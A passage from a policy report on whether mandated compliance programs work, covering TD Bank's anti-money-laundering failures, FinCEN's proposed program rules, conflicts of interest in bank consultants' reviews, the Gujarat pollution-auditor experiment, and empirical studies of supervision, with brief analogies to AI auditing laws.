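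The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. TD eventually filed reports on more than $300 million of the transactions by Sze's network, over 70 percent of the total, though many were late. Only six of the reports named Sze as a subject, and those six covered less than a tenth of Sze's activity. An examiner counting reports would have concluded that TD was reporting most of the scheme, even though a detective reading them would have had trouble identifying who ran it.

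Sze had tried to launder money through many banks, and told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive policies, so he took most of his business there. This suggests that other banks' controls affected his choice of bank, but also that strict banks partly send criminals to lax ones. If so, total laundering falls by less than a strict bank's own results imply.

Official reviews only partly show how useful the reports are. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 percent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That estimate does not measure what share of the reports anyone uses. Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish yearly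 statistics on its use of the reports, but GAO found in 2022 that the department's first attempt lacked those statistics.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. This figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Still, the banks do not learn which of their reports helped, so they have little basis for writing better ones.

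Banks have a reason to file more reports. For each report a bank willfully fails to file, FinCEN can impose a penalty of up to $69,733 or the amount of the transaction, whichever is greater, with a cap of $278,937. The law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and carries almost no legal risk, so a cautious investigator will file when in doubt. The extra reports may make the important ones harder to find.

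TD had the opposite problem and filed more than 6,000 reports late. The same way of measuring a program can encourage both failures. A bank that expects examiners to look at individual alerts, but not to ask about transactions it doesn't monitor, will report too much about the ones it monitors and may decide to leave the others unmonitored.

### FinCEN's two attempts to redefine an adequate program

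Congress tried to direct banks toward more useful work in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. It kept the words "reasonably designed" but added that programs should be risk-based, with more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. A few months earlier, FinCEN had suggested a more ambitious test, asking the public whether an adequate program should also have to give the authorities highly useful information. Banks would then be judged on their results as well as their procedures.

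In July 2024, FinCEN proposed to require "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" programs. Each institution would have had to assess and document its risks, base its program on the result, and have its board approve and oversee the program. FinCEN received 86 public comments and summarized them in its replacement proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

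Commenters generally liked the new wording but wanted to know what it meant. Several asked FinCEN to state that a reasonably designed program need not be perfect, much as advisers had asked the SEC in 2003. Many objected that banks already assessed their risks and that the rule would add another box-ticking exercise. They also feared that examiners would still penalize a bank that moved staff away from low-risk customers, because the proposal would only have required banks to consider higher and lower risks, wording that no commenter supported.

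FinCEN withdrew the 2024 proposal when it published the new one in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that supervisors had a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". The new proposal would divide the legal test in two. A bank would have to establish a program with risk-based policies reasonably designed to ensure compliance, and then maintain the program by carrying it out "in all material respects". If a bank had properly established its program, supervisors would generally act only on significant or systemic failures to carry it out. They would also have to give FinCEN a chance to comment before taking any significant action.

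The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules in April. The Federal Reserve followed in July and promised to emphasize systemic flaws over isolated ones (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*). According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and that an effective program need not prevent every minor misuse. This gives the 2024 commenters much of what they asked for.

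The consultancy K2 Integrity pointed out that some of the most important guidance is in the explanatory preamble, which may carry less weight with examiners and enforcers than the rule itself. The reform will therefore depend on whether the agencies follow the preamble.

The proposed standard would still have allowed the 2024 penalties against TD, because a bank that ignored 92 percent of its transactions had a systemic failure by any definition. It is less clear that the standard would have helped the OCC act sooner. The OCC found problems with high-risk customers in 2015 and with late software projects in 2018, and TD could have argued that each was an isolated problem it was already fixing. Supervisors often have to act on partial evidence to stop a systemic failure early, and a higher threshold would make that harder.

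According to DLA Piper (2026), the proposal would also direct auditors and examiners not to substitute their own subjective judgment for a bank's risk-based and reasonably designed program. This would protect a careful bank from an examiner with a fixed idea of what every program should contain. But examiners also have to be able to question a rating like TD's. In 2018 the bank lowered its risk rating for ACH payments from high to medium without recording a reason, and it continued to monitor almost no domestic ACH payments. The rule would probably permit an examiner to question that rating, because a program based on an unexplained rating is hard to call reasonably designed, but the bank would have a new argument against the examiner.

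There is also a good case for the reform. Examiners who penalize small paperwork errors push banks toward unnecessary reports and away from harder investigations. A bank that could safely spend less time on ordinary customers would have more staff to investigate someone like Sze. Whether it would use them that way depends on its budget, and TD's managers would probably have welcomed permission to monitor less.

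FinCEN had not issued a final rule by September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar to help banks prepare for one. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' program rules as proposals. On November 17, FinCEN proposed separate changes to the customer checks. The FDIC (2026) welcomed them, and its chairman, Travis Hill, said more flexibility would let banks focus on the greatest threats.

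## Annual reviews, certifications and paid outside reviewers

TD Bank's internal auditors and three outside consultants all found weaknesses in its compliance program before the bank pleaded guilty. Their findings were largely right, but managers did little about them.

Financial regulators require periodic reviews because a compliance program that suits a firm now may not suit it after the business changes. Whether a review helps depends on who does it, what evidence they use, who reads the result and whether anyone has to act on it. The requirements differ a lot on these points and leave some unspecified.

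### Five kinds of review

Rule 206(4)-7 leaves investment advisers the most freedom. It does not specify who must conduct the annual review, and the adviser need not report the result to anyone. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said the review should consider compliance problems from the past year, changes in the business and changes in the law. For example, if a broker buys an adviser, the adviser should ask whether its policies address the new incentive to send client trades to its owner. The SEC also encouraged extra reviews after significant events.

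Mutual funds have less freedom. The fund's chief compliance officer must give the board a written report each year on how the policies worked, what changed, what the officer recommends changing, and any material compliance problems. The board also approves the officer's pay. The officer may be an employee of the company that manages the fund, and the SEC expected this to be common. It reasoned that an insider could hear directly from traders, while an outsider would depend on what senior managers passed on.

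Brokers produce two reports. Under rule 3120, the firm must designate senior staff to test its supervisory procedures and report to senior management. FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a procedure that requires a department head to initial every new account form before the first trade. The testers must verify that procedures like this are reasonably designed, and the firm must amend those that are not. They can test a risk-based sample each year. Brokers with at least $200 million in revenue must add figures on customer complaints and internal investigations to this report. The other report, under rule 3130, describes how the firm keeps its policies up to date, and supports a certification by the chief executive.

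Banks must have their programs independently tested.

| Review | Who does it | Written report | Who must receive it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's annual review | Anyone the adviser chooses | Not required | Nobody | Not specified |
| Fund's annual review | Chief compliance officer reports on it | Required | Fund's board | Officer recommends any material changes |
| Broker's testing report (rule 3120) | Designated senior staff | Required | Senior management | Firm amends procedures that testing shows to be inadequate |
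| Broker's process report (rule 3130) | Any senior licensed employee the firm designates | Required | Chief executive, board and audit committee | Chief executive certifies the processes |
| Bank's independent testing | Internal auditors or an outside firm | Not specified in the program rule | Not specified in the program rule | Not specified in the program rule |

None of these rules requires the firm to routinely send its review to the regulator, though examiners can ask for it. California's SB 53 most resembles the rule for advisers, because it does not specify who must conduct the yearly review or require a written record of it.

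### What a chief executive certifies

FINRA's *Notice to Members 04-79* (2004) introduced an annual certification that brokers' chief executives have had to sign since December 2004. The current text is in FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*. The chief executive certifies that the firm has processes to establish, review, test and modify its policies, and that he or she has met with the chief compliance officer in the past 12 months to discuss them.

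The chief executive certifies that the firm has processes for finding and fixing gaps in its policies, not that the policies work. A chief executive could therefore truthfully sign in April even if testers had found serious gaps in March. The supporting report "need not contain any conclusions" from the testing.

The certification still has some uses. At their meeting, the chief executive and the compliance officer must discuss significant compliance problems and plans for new lines of business, so the chief executive cannot easily claim later that nobody raised them. The certification also gives the compliance officer some leverage, because the chief executive's signing it violates FINRA's rules if the compliance officer has concluded that it lacks an adequate basis. But this leverage doesn't exist when one person holds both jobs, which FINRA allows.

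The SEC's market access rule goes further and requires the chief executive to certify that the controls themselves comply. The SEC found Knight Capital's 2012 certification defective because it covered only the firm's processes. The stricter wording gives a chief executive more reason to ask hard questions before signing. But no chief executive can personally test every control at a large broker, so the certification's reliability depends on testing done by others.

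### The SEC's short-lived documentation rule

The 2003 rules required advisers to keep any records documenting their annual review, but not to create them. Some advisers therefore told examiners they had done the review but had no record of it. In August 2023 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to adopt rules that, among other things, required all registered advisers to document the review in writing. That requirement took effect in November.

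Most of the package regulated the fees, disclosures and side deals of advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds, rather than annual reviews. The SEC estimated its total cost at $5.4 billion. Six industry groups sued, and on June 5, 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the whole package. Engelhardt (2024), in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote for the court that one of the two powers the SEC relied on protects retail customers, not investors in private funds. The other is a power to prevent fraud, and the court held that the SEC must define a fraudulent practice before it prescribes ways to prevent it and cannot use this power to require disclosure and reporting.

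The industry groups' challenge did not specifically address the documentation duty, according to LexBlog. But at oral argument their lawyers urged the court not to save any part of the package, and the court agreed and struck down all of it. The duty was the only part already in effect. Debevoise's *Fifth Circuit Banishes SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules to a Galaxy PFAR* (2024) gives the duty's expected end date as July 29, 2024, when the decision would formally take effect, about eight months after the duty began.

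Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) notes that many advisers were already writing up their reviews. The ruling therefore probably changed little at careful firms, but the court's reading of the anti-fraud power may matter more. Morgan Lewis said firms might use that reading to challenge the SEC's advertising rule. The SEC adopted rule 206(4)-7 under the same power, so an adviser accused of an inadequate program might try the same argument.

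A written review can also hurt the firm that writes it. The next examiner can use an honest list of weaknesses to decide where to look, and investors who sue may obtain it, so the firm has a reason to keep the document bland. The 2023 rule would have made it easier to prove that a review took place, but an examiner would still have had to assess its quality.

### How a review becomes a formality

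Suppose a compliance officer discovers that an adviser's most important client is getting better prices than the others, with the chief executive's approval. If the chief executive sets the officer's pay, the officer has a strong reason to leave this out of the annual review.

Some rules limit this conflict by changing whom the reviewer answers to. FINRA generally prohibits supervisors from reporting to, or having their pay set by, the people they supervise. A branch inspector may not work at the branch or report to anyone who does. A firm too small to comply can claim an exception if it documents its reasons. Mutual fund compliance officers have stronger protection because only the board can remove them. But direct access to the board helps only if the reviewer uses it, and TD's internal auditors made little use of theirs.

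Reviews also lose value when the reviewer uses the same checklist every year. A checklist is cheap and lets a firm compare one year with the next, but it directs attention to controls the firm already has, as Knight's reviews did.

The remedy is to start from what has changed or gone wrong. FINRA suggests that testers consider new products, customer complaints, past deficiencies, staff dismissals, subjects regulators have flagged, and the activities that bring in the most revenue. It adds that a clean record is not a reason to leave an area out. Such a review might have helped Marathon, because a reviewer who began with its business rather than its manual could have asked how it handled information from creditors' committees.

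A good finding does not fix a problem if the firm can put off acting on it, as TD did for years. FINRA requires a firm's testing report to identify the changes the firm still needs to make, but sets no general deadline for making them.

Firms can counter delay by giving each finding a deadline and a person responsible for it, starting the next review with overdue findings, and reporting them to the board. Someone must also enforce the deadlines. The OCC, for example, threatened to make TD's US banks shrink if they missed their deadlines.

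### New York's cases against bank consultants

An outside reviewer may depend on the firm for the next contract, even though the reviewer does not depend on the chief executive for a salary. Regulators often order a troubled bank to hire an independent consultant, and the bank usually chooses and pays the consultant. Consultants hired in 2011 to review foreclosure abuses billed more than $2 billion before regulators canceled the project, according to Carrier Management (2013).

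From 2013 to 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) took action against three consulting firms over such work. State law lets DFS decide who may see banks' confidential supervisory information. Consultants can do almost no regulatory work for New York banks without that information, so DFS could put great pressure on them without going to court.

In 2004 Standard Chartered, a British bank, agreed with state and federal regulators to hire an independent firm to review its anti-money-laundering controls in New York. It hired Deloitte's financial advisory unit. New York's Department of Financial Services found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The recommendation explained how banks could manipulate the messages that accompany dollar payments to evade controls. A senior Deloitte employee had also illegally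 emailed the bank confidential reports about two other clients.

In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to accept no new consulting work at DFS-regulated banks for a year. According to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*, Deloitte stressed in its defense that DFS had found no evidence that it knew of, aided or concealed any violation by Standard Chartered. This was true, but the missing recommendation looked important by then, because in 2012 the bank had settled charges that it moved about $250 billion through New York for Iranian customers and hid their identities partly by manipulating payment messages.

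Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired PwC in June 2007 to identify payments it had made for customers in countries under US sanctions. Near the end of the one-year job, PwC learned that the bank had told its staff to strip information from payment messages that would have exposed such customers. PwC acknowledged that it would have investigated more deeply had it known this earlier. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) accused PwC of giving in to the bank and removing important information from its report, including an English translation of the instructions, according to Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014).

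PwC paid $25 million in August 2014, and its regulatory advisory unit agreed not to take new work requiring the department's approval for two years. The agreement criticized PwC's objectivity but apparently did not find that it had broken the law (Posner 2014). PwC replied that the case concerned a single job, more than six years old, and that its detailed report had disclosed the relevant facts it learned after its search (Business Insurance, *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*).

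The bank had settled with DFS for $250 million in 2013. After DFS learned about the changes to the report, it fined the bank another $315 million in November 2014 for pressuring its consultant and misleading regulators, according to the Bank of England's *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017).

The third case, Promontory Financial Group, is the best documented because DFS published the firm's internal emails. Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory in 2010 to review the bank's past payments. Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project, and its reports went to regulators. DFS's *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) quotes one Promontory analyst, who wrote that the most important thing was to finish without "jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

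The report describes many small changes in the bank's favor. After the bank's lawyer asked for a less alarming version, Promontory changed a statement that certain transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities" to say that they "may be of interest". It dropped the term "potential violations" and removed the names of branches that might have led to more questions. It included a timeline showing that possible violations had fallen at the bank's Jersey office, but left out timelines for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. An analyst had predicted that the bank would push back against this "painful information". One managing director testified that he took a request for a more "sterile" title to mean a factually accurate one.

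DFS announced on August 3, 2015 that it intended to deny Promontory access to confidential information until further notice. American Banker's *Promontory to Pay $15M, Negotiates NY Ban Down to Six Months* reported that Promontory vowed to sue but settled two weeks later. It paid $15 million and agreed not to take new work requiring such access for six months. In its agreement with DFS, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, it conceded only that its actions in the work, which was by then about five years old, had "in certain instances" fallen short of the department's current requirements.

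Promontory argued that DFS had taken a handful of emails out of context. According to the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists, Promontory had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it said the two-year investigation had found no substantive errors. Promontory employees also testified that the bank's lawyers had objected to the word "violations" because it implied a legal judgment.

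Some of this is reasonable, since a consultant should let a client correct mistakes and it was up to the authorities to decide whether a payment broke the law. The timelines are much harder to defend. A report can mislead by its choice of figures even if every figure is correct, so the absence of errors does not answer the main complaint. DFS had partly relied on Promontory's work when it decided how to settle with Standard Chartered in 2012.

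As part of the Deloitte agreement, DFS adopted a code of conduct for consultants whom banks hire under its orders. The consultant and the bank must disclose the consultant's work for the bank over the previous three years. The final report must list the bank employees who made substantive comments on drafts, and the consultant and the bank must record every recommendation the bank rejected. The consultant meets with DFS at least monthly and can do so without the bank. Promontory also agreed to document any changes it made at a client's suggestion.

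These rules would have exposed most of the edits described above, because DFS could have asked why a recommendation or a phrase had disappeared. They would do less about a consultant who anticipates what the client wants and leaves out unwelcome findings from the start, and the bank still pays the consultant.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a different arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Because the plants chose their auditors, an auditor known for strict readings could expect to lose business.

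*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants each received a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. Other technicians back-checked the auditors' readings by repeating the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

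Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

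Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The average effect was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close them.

The old system in Gujarat had the same basic conflict of interest as the New York cases, because the reviewed company chose and paid the reviewer while a regulator relied on the report. Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 will face a version of this conflict from 2028, since the developer is barred from tying their fee to the result but will still be their client. Licensing AI auditors could keep out incompetent ones but would not remove the conflict.

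The experiment is a limited guide for other industries. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. A regulator that adopted only central payment might see a much smaller effect. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors with no other ties to the company, and few outside organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models.

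Pollution is also easier to check than a compliance program. Competent technicians who measure the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar numbers, so a large difference is suspicious. But experts can disagree in good faith about whether a bank's program is reasonably designed. A second evaluator could repeat the test of an AI developer's filter and compare the share of dangerous requests it blocked. It would be much harder to settle with a back-check whether the developer had chosen the right test or needed a better safeguard.

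## Evidence on whether mandated programs changed behavior

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to whether compliance programs usually work, because regulators mostly publish findings about programs that failed. They don't issue an order when a bank turns away a money launderer. To find out what programs achieve, researchers have to compare firms that had one with similar firms that did not. They have done this more often for polluting factories than for banks or investment advisers.

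There are three separate questions: whether having a program reduces a firm's violations, whether a law requiring programs reduces violations across an industry, and whether inspection reduces violations. A program may work well when a committed chief executive chooses to set it up, but the same documents may achieve nothing at a firm that wrote them only because it had to. Inspection might improve conduct even at firms with poor programs, since people tend to behave better when they expect an examiner.

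### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing violations at firms with large and small compliance departments can mislead, because violations can cause a firm to hire compliance staff. In 2012, HSBC had a very large compliance department and a terrible record, but it had hired most of those staff because of the scandal. A researcher who compared banks that year might have concluded that compliance staff do no good.

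Studies of inspection have the same problem. Larger and riskier banks get more attention from supervisors, as Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser point out in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Heavily supervised banks can therefore look worse than others even if supervision makes them safer.

Better programs also find more violations. Suppose one firm commits 100 violations in a year and detects 10 of them, while a firm with a stronger program commits 40 and detects 20. Comparing recorded violations would make the second firm look twice as bad, although it broke the law less than half as often.

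Managers' attitudes can bias the comparison in the other direction. Managers who care about obeying the law are more likely to set up a program, and they would probably have run a cleaner firm even without one. Researchers discussed this problem at a Harvard conference summarized in Coglianese and Nash (2005), *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, and one participant suspected that formal management systems were only a by-product of whatever had led the firm to improve. This is hard to test with a survey because almost any manager will claim to be committed.

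Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary program for metal finishers. About 300 firms joined and could show that they polluted less than in 1992. Jason Scott Johnston, who presented a study of the program at the Harvard conference, found that many of the improvements had come before the program began.

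Companies have trouble evaluating their own programs for similar reasons. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, notes that managers, like prosecutors and courts, struggle to determine what a company's compliance spending achieves.

The most convincing studies use an event that changed the rules or the inspectors for some firms but not others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' conduct. If the two groups followed similar trends before the event and diverged after it, the event is the most likely cause.

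### Firms that have programs

Coglianese and Nash (2021), in *Compliance Management Systems*, reviewed research on firms' systems for identifying their legal duties, assigning responsibility for them, tracking progress and correcting failures. They found evidence that firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed their risks better, but that the effects were "rather modest". They concluded that compliance in large organizations also depends on managers' attitudes, the firm's culture and its information technology. Where the studies compare firms that chose a system with firms that did not, part of the effect may be due to the kind of manager who chooses one rather than the system itself.

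Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law, and tried to separate the formal parts of a program from the management behind it. *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?* (2009) reported that businesses with more of the formal elements also managed compliance better in practice, but that managers' commitment to compliance, their oversight and planning, and the resources they had were at least as important. Their earlier article on the same survey found that many businesses had only partly implemented their systems, and that those that had faced enforcement action had done more.

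This fits what happened at TD Bank, which had the formal elements of a program but not the budget to make them work. However, the survey relied on businesses' descriptions of themselves, and those with impressive systems might have been more inclined to give flattering answers about everything else. It also measured how well businesses managed compliance, not how often they broke the law.

A compliance professional writing in ACC Docket, a magazine for corporate lawyers, asked whether programs built on official US guidance had reduced the rate of corporate crime, and was "hard pressed" to find support for the idea. This is weak evidence that the programs failed, because nobody has a good measure of that rate. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes the scholars Lund and Sarin, who warn that without better data on corporate crime, enforcement "plows forward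 blindly".

### Factories that had to write a plan

The best evidence on mandates comes from laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, fourteen US states began requiring factories to study how they used these chemicals and plan reductions. These laws closely resemble the financial mandates because they did not limit releases or prescribe equipment.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare plants in these states with plants elsewhere. Releases fell more at the plants that were required to plan, and those plants were also more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash's 2005 article, the additional reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per plant.

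A mandate can have this effect even where, as in Massachusetts, the law does not require anyone to act on the plan. Finding waste takes time and money, and a manager who does not expect to find much may never look unless the law requires it. Once engineers discover that the plant is losing expensive solvent through a leaking valve, for example, the company will probably fix the valve to save money. Bennear also argued that planning laws can work by giving regulators more information.

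The main reason to doubt the result is the data. Plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database, generally using engineering calculations. They have to report a chemical only if they use enough of it, and the threshold for manufacturing and processing is 25,000 pounds a year. A plant that cuts its use from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 can stop reporting, so its recorded releases drop to zero even though the plant has hardly changed.

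Plants that fall below reporting thresholds drop out of the data, which can distort the figures a lot. A companion study of Massachusetts found that this might account for up to 40 percent of the state's recorded decline in releases (Stavins and Miller 2004, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*). Bennear's estimate is not necessarily 40 percent too high, because plants in states without planning laws can also drop out. But if the laws encouraged plants to get just below a threshold, the laws would look more effective than they were. To check for this kind of problem, Bennear also examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals.

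Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, also found that pollution prevention programs reduced releases. They used 16 years of data on nearly 6,500 plants and found a reduction of 11 to 15 percent. Their study covered both federal and state programs, many of them voluntary, so it is weaker evidence about mandates than Bennear's, and it relies on the same self-reported data. Another study of pollution prevention plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

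It is less clear how long the benefit of a planning law lasts. Firms will probably find the cheapest savings in their first plan, so each later plan should yield less unless the plant changes. Some participants at the Harvard conference expected the opposite, because information from a plan takes time to reach the engineers who design the next product or production line. A 16-year average cannot settle this, since it could reflect a steady benefit or a large early one that faded. The answer matters for financial mandates, which require annual reviews on the assumption that firms will keep finding useful things in them.

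Other efforts to change how companies manage pollution have had mixed results. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those plants reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at plants without systems, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. This evidence, too, came from managers' own reports. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) quotes Coglianese and Nash's assessment that mandatory programs appear to have "the clearest and strongest effects", but stresses how little evidence there is.

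Many participants at the conference also thought that the largest environmental improvements require major investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that a duty to plan would produce either. This is a serious limit for finance because a bank that monitors more transactions has to pay for software and investigators and may lose customers, whereas a factory that wastes less solvent saves money. TD's staff had already found gaps in its monitoring, so the bank needed a reason to pay to close them more than it needed a better plan.

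Planning also takes up managers' time, even when it changes nothing. One conference participant guessed that the paperwork for a federal rule on preventing chemical accidents took companies close to 100,000 hours of management time a year. Few studies weigh the benefits of planning against the time it takes.

### Investment advisers who changed inspectors

Before 2012, the SEC oversaw midsize investment advisers, which manage between $25 million and $100 million, as well as larger ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 moved the midsize firms to state regulators on January 1, 2012, so that the SEC could supervise hedge funds and other private funds. Firms in New York and Wyoming stayed with the SEC because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming did not regulate them. Congress selected firms by size rather than by how they treated their clients, so the change is close to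 an experiment.

Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that moved from SEC to state regulation with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC, excluding those with more than $1 billion under management. They tracked client complaints against nearly 90,000 representatives of these firms from 2009 to 2014, then calculated the difference between the two groups' changes in complaint rate after the move.

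A representative's yearly chance of receiving a complaint rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at the firms that moved, relative to the others, or about 30 to 40 percent of the 1.07 percent average for the whole period. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2012, and the gap lasted to the end of the study. Complaints in the whole sample fell as the financial crisis receded, from 1.69 percent of representatives in 2009 to 0.68 percent in 2014, so the estimate reflects a difference between the groups rather than a general rise in complaints.

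Complaints claiming at least $100,000 in damages increased even more, by 55 percent of their usual rate. Clients more often alleged that advisers had breached their fiduciary duty or misrepresented important facts. Allegations of outright fraud did not rise significantly. This pattern suggests that advisers became less careful or more influenced by conflicts of interest, but that few turned to stealing.

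A rise in complaints does not necessarily mean worse conduct. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, pointed out that a change of regulator can alter the chance of detecting misconduct and the number of false alarms. State officials might, for instance, have been better at encouraging cheated clients to come forward. If so, complaints should have risen most in states with well-funded regulators and at firms near the regulator's office. Charoenwong and colleagues instead found that complaints rose most where regulators had fewer staff per adviser or slower budget growth, and at firms farther from the regulator. Complaints also rose most among firms whose clients were mainly ordinary investors, who are less likely to notice a change of regulator and start watching their adviser more closely.

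The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The firms that stayed with the SEC are an imperfect comparison group because the SEC's workload changed too. If the SEC used the time it saved to examine those firms more thoroughly, part of the gap would come from their improved conduct. Charoenwong and colleagues call the magnitude suggestive. They also found weakly significant evidence that state regulators were less likely to act after a complaint.

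The move may also have changed the advisers' legal duties. Rule 206(4)-7 applies only to advisers registered, or required to register, with the SEC, so firms that left SEC registration no longer had a federal duty to maintain a compliance program, although some states may have imposed a similar one. Charoenwong and colleagues treat the rules as unchanged and attribute the rise in complaints to weaker oversight, but part of the rise could have come from firms dropping or neglecting their programs.

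The differences between states favor the study's explanation. The federal rule stopped applying to every firm that moved, so its loss would not easily explain why complaints rose most where regulators had the least money and staff. But firms might also have abandoned their programs sooner where they did not expect regulators to visit. The study is good evidence that oversight matters, but it does not show how much the program rule contributed.

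### Savings banks that nobody examined

A more extreme case more clearly separates the effect of inspection from the effect of the rules. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks, or thrifts, in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 employees in its supervision department, 37 left rather than relocate, and most of the 11 who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents then had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*.

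The thrifts still had to obey the same federal regulations as thrifts elsewhere, but hardly anyone checked whether they did. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that these thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which absorbs losses poorly. More of them failed as a result, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

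In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 examiners and supervisors from other regions for six weeks of intensive examinations. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after these reinforcements arrived. This timing strengthens the case that the shortage of examiners had caused it. A regional boom and bust could also have encouraged reckless lending, but it would have affected other local lenders too, and Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor.

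The study covers a regulator that lost most of its staff at once, which is rare, so it does not show what would happen if a regulator cut its examinations by a tenth. It also measures risk-taking, much of which was probably legal. An examiner who can see a risky loan in a thrift's accounts may not see a trader sharing inside information. Still, the thrifts are the clearest example of firms behaving differently under the same rules once inspections lapsed.

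Studies of ordinary differences in bank supervision reach compatible results. Federal Reserve examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts, and a bank of a given size may rank among the largest in one district but not in another. Hirtle and colleagues used these differences to compare similar banks, and found that those with more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or being less profitable.

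*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2022) studies banks that came under stricter supervisors after the Office of Thrift Supervision was abolished. These banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 percent on average. The increase was largest at well-capitalized banks and at banks that changed their management practices after the switch. The result suggests that a strict supervisor can improve a bank's management as well as restrict its activities, although lending is not a measure of legal compliance.

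### No direct test of the financial mandates

Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether rule 206(4)-7 or the bank program rule reduced violations. Such a test would be difficult because neither the SEC nor the FDIC left a similar group of its own firms without the duty. The SEC's rule took effect for all of its advisers at once, in 2004, and the FDIC's rule applied to every bank it supervised from April 1987.

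A researcher could compare SEC-registered advisers with smaller, state-supervised ones before and after 2004. But the SEC was prosecuting the mutual fund scandals in the same years, which would have frightened many firms into behaving better even without a new rule. For banks, the main obstacle is that nobody can measure money laundering itself.

The question would have been much easier to answer if the SEC had applied its rule to a random half of small advisers a year earlier than to the others, because researchers could then have compared client complaints in the two groups. Regulators seldom stagger rules this way, and evidence is also weak well beyond finance. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found that claims for and against different types of regulation were too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on which type works under what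 conditions was lacking.

### The case that programs are cosmetic

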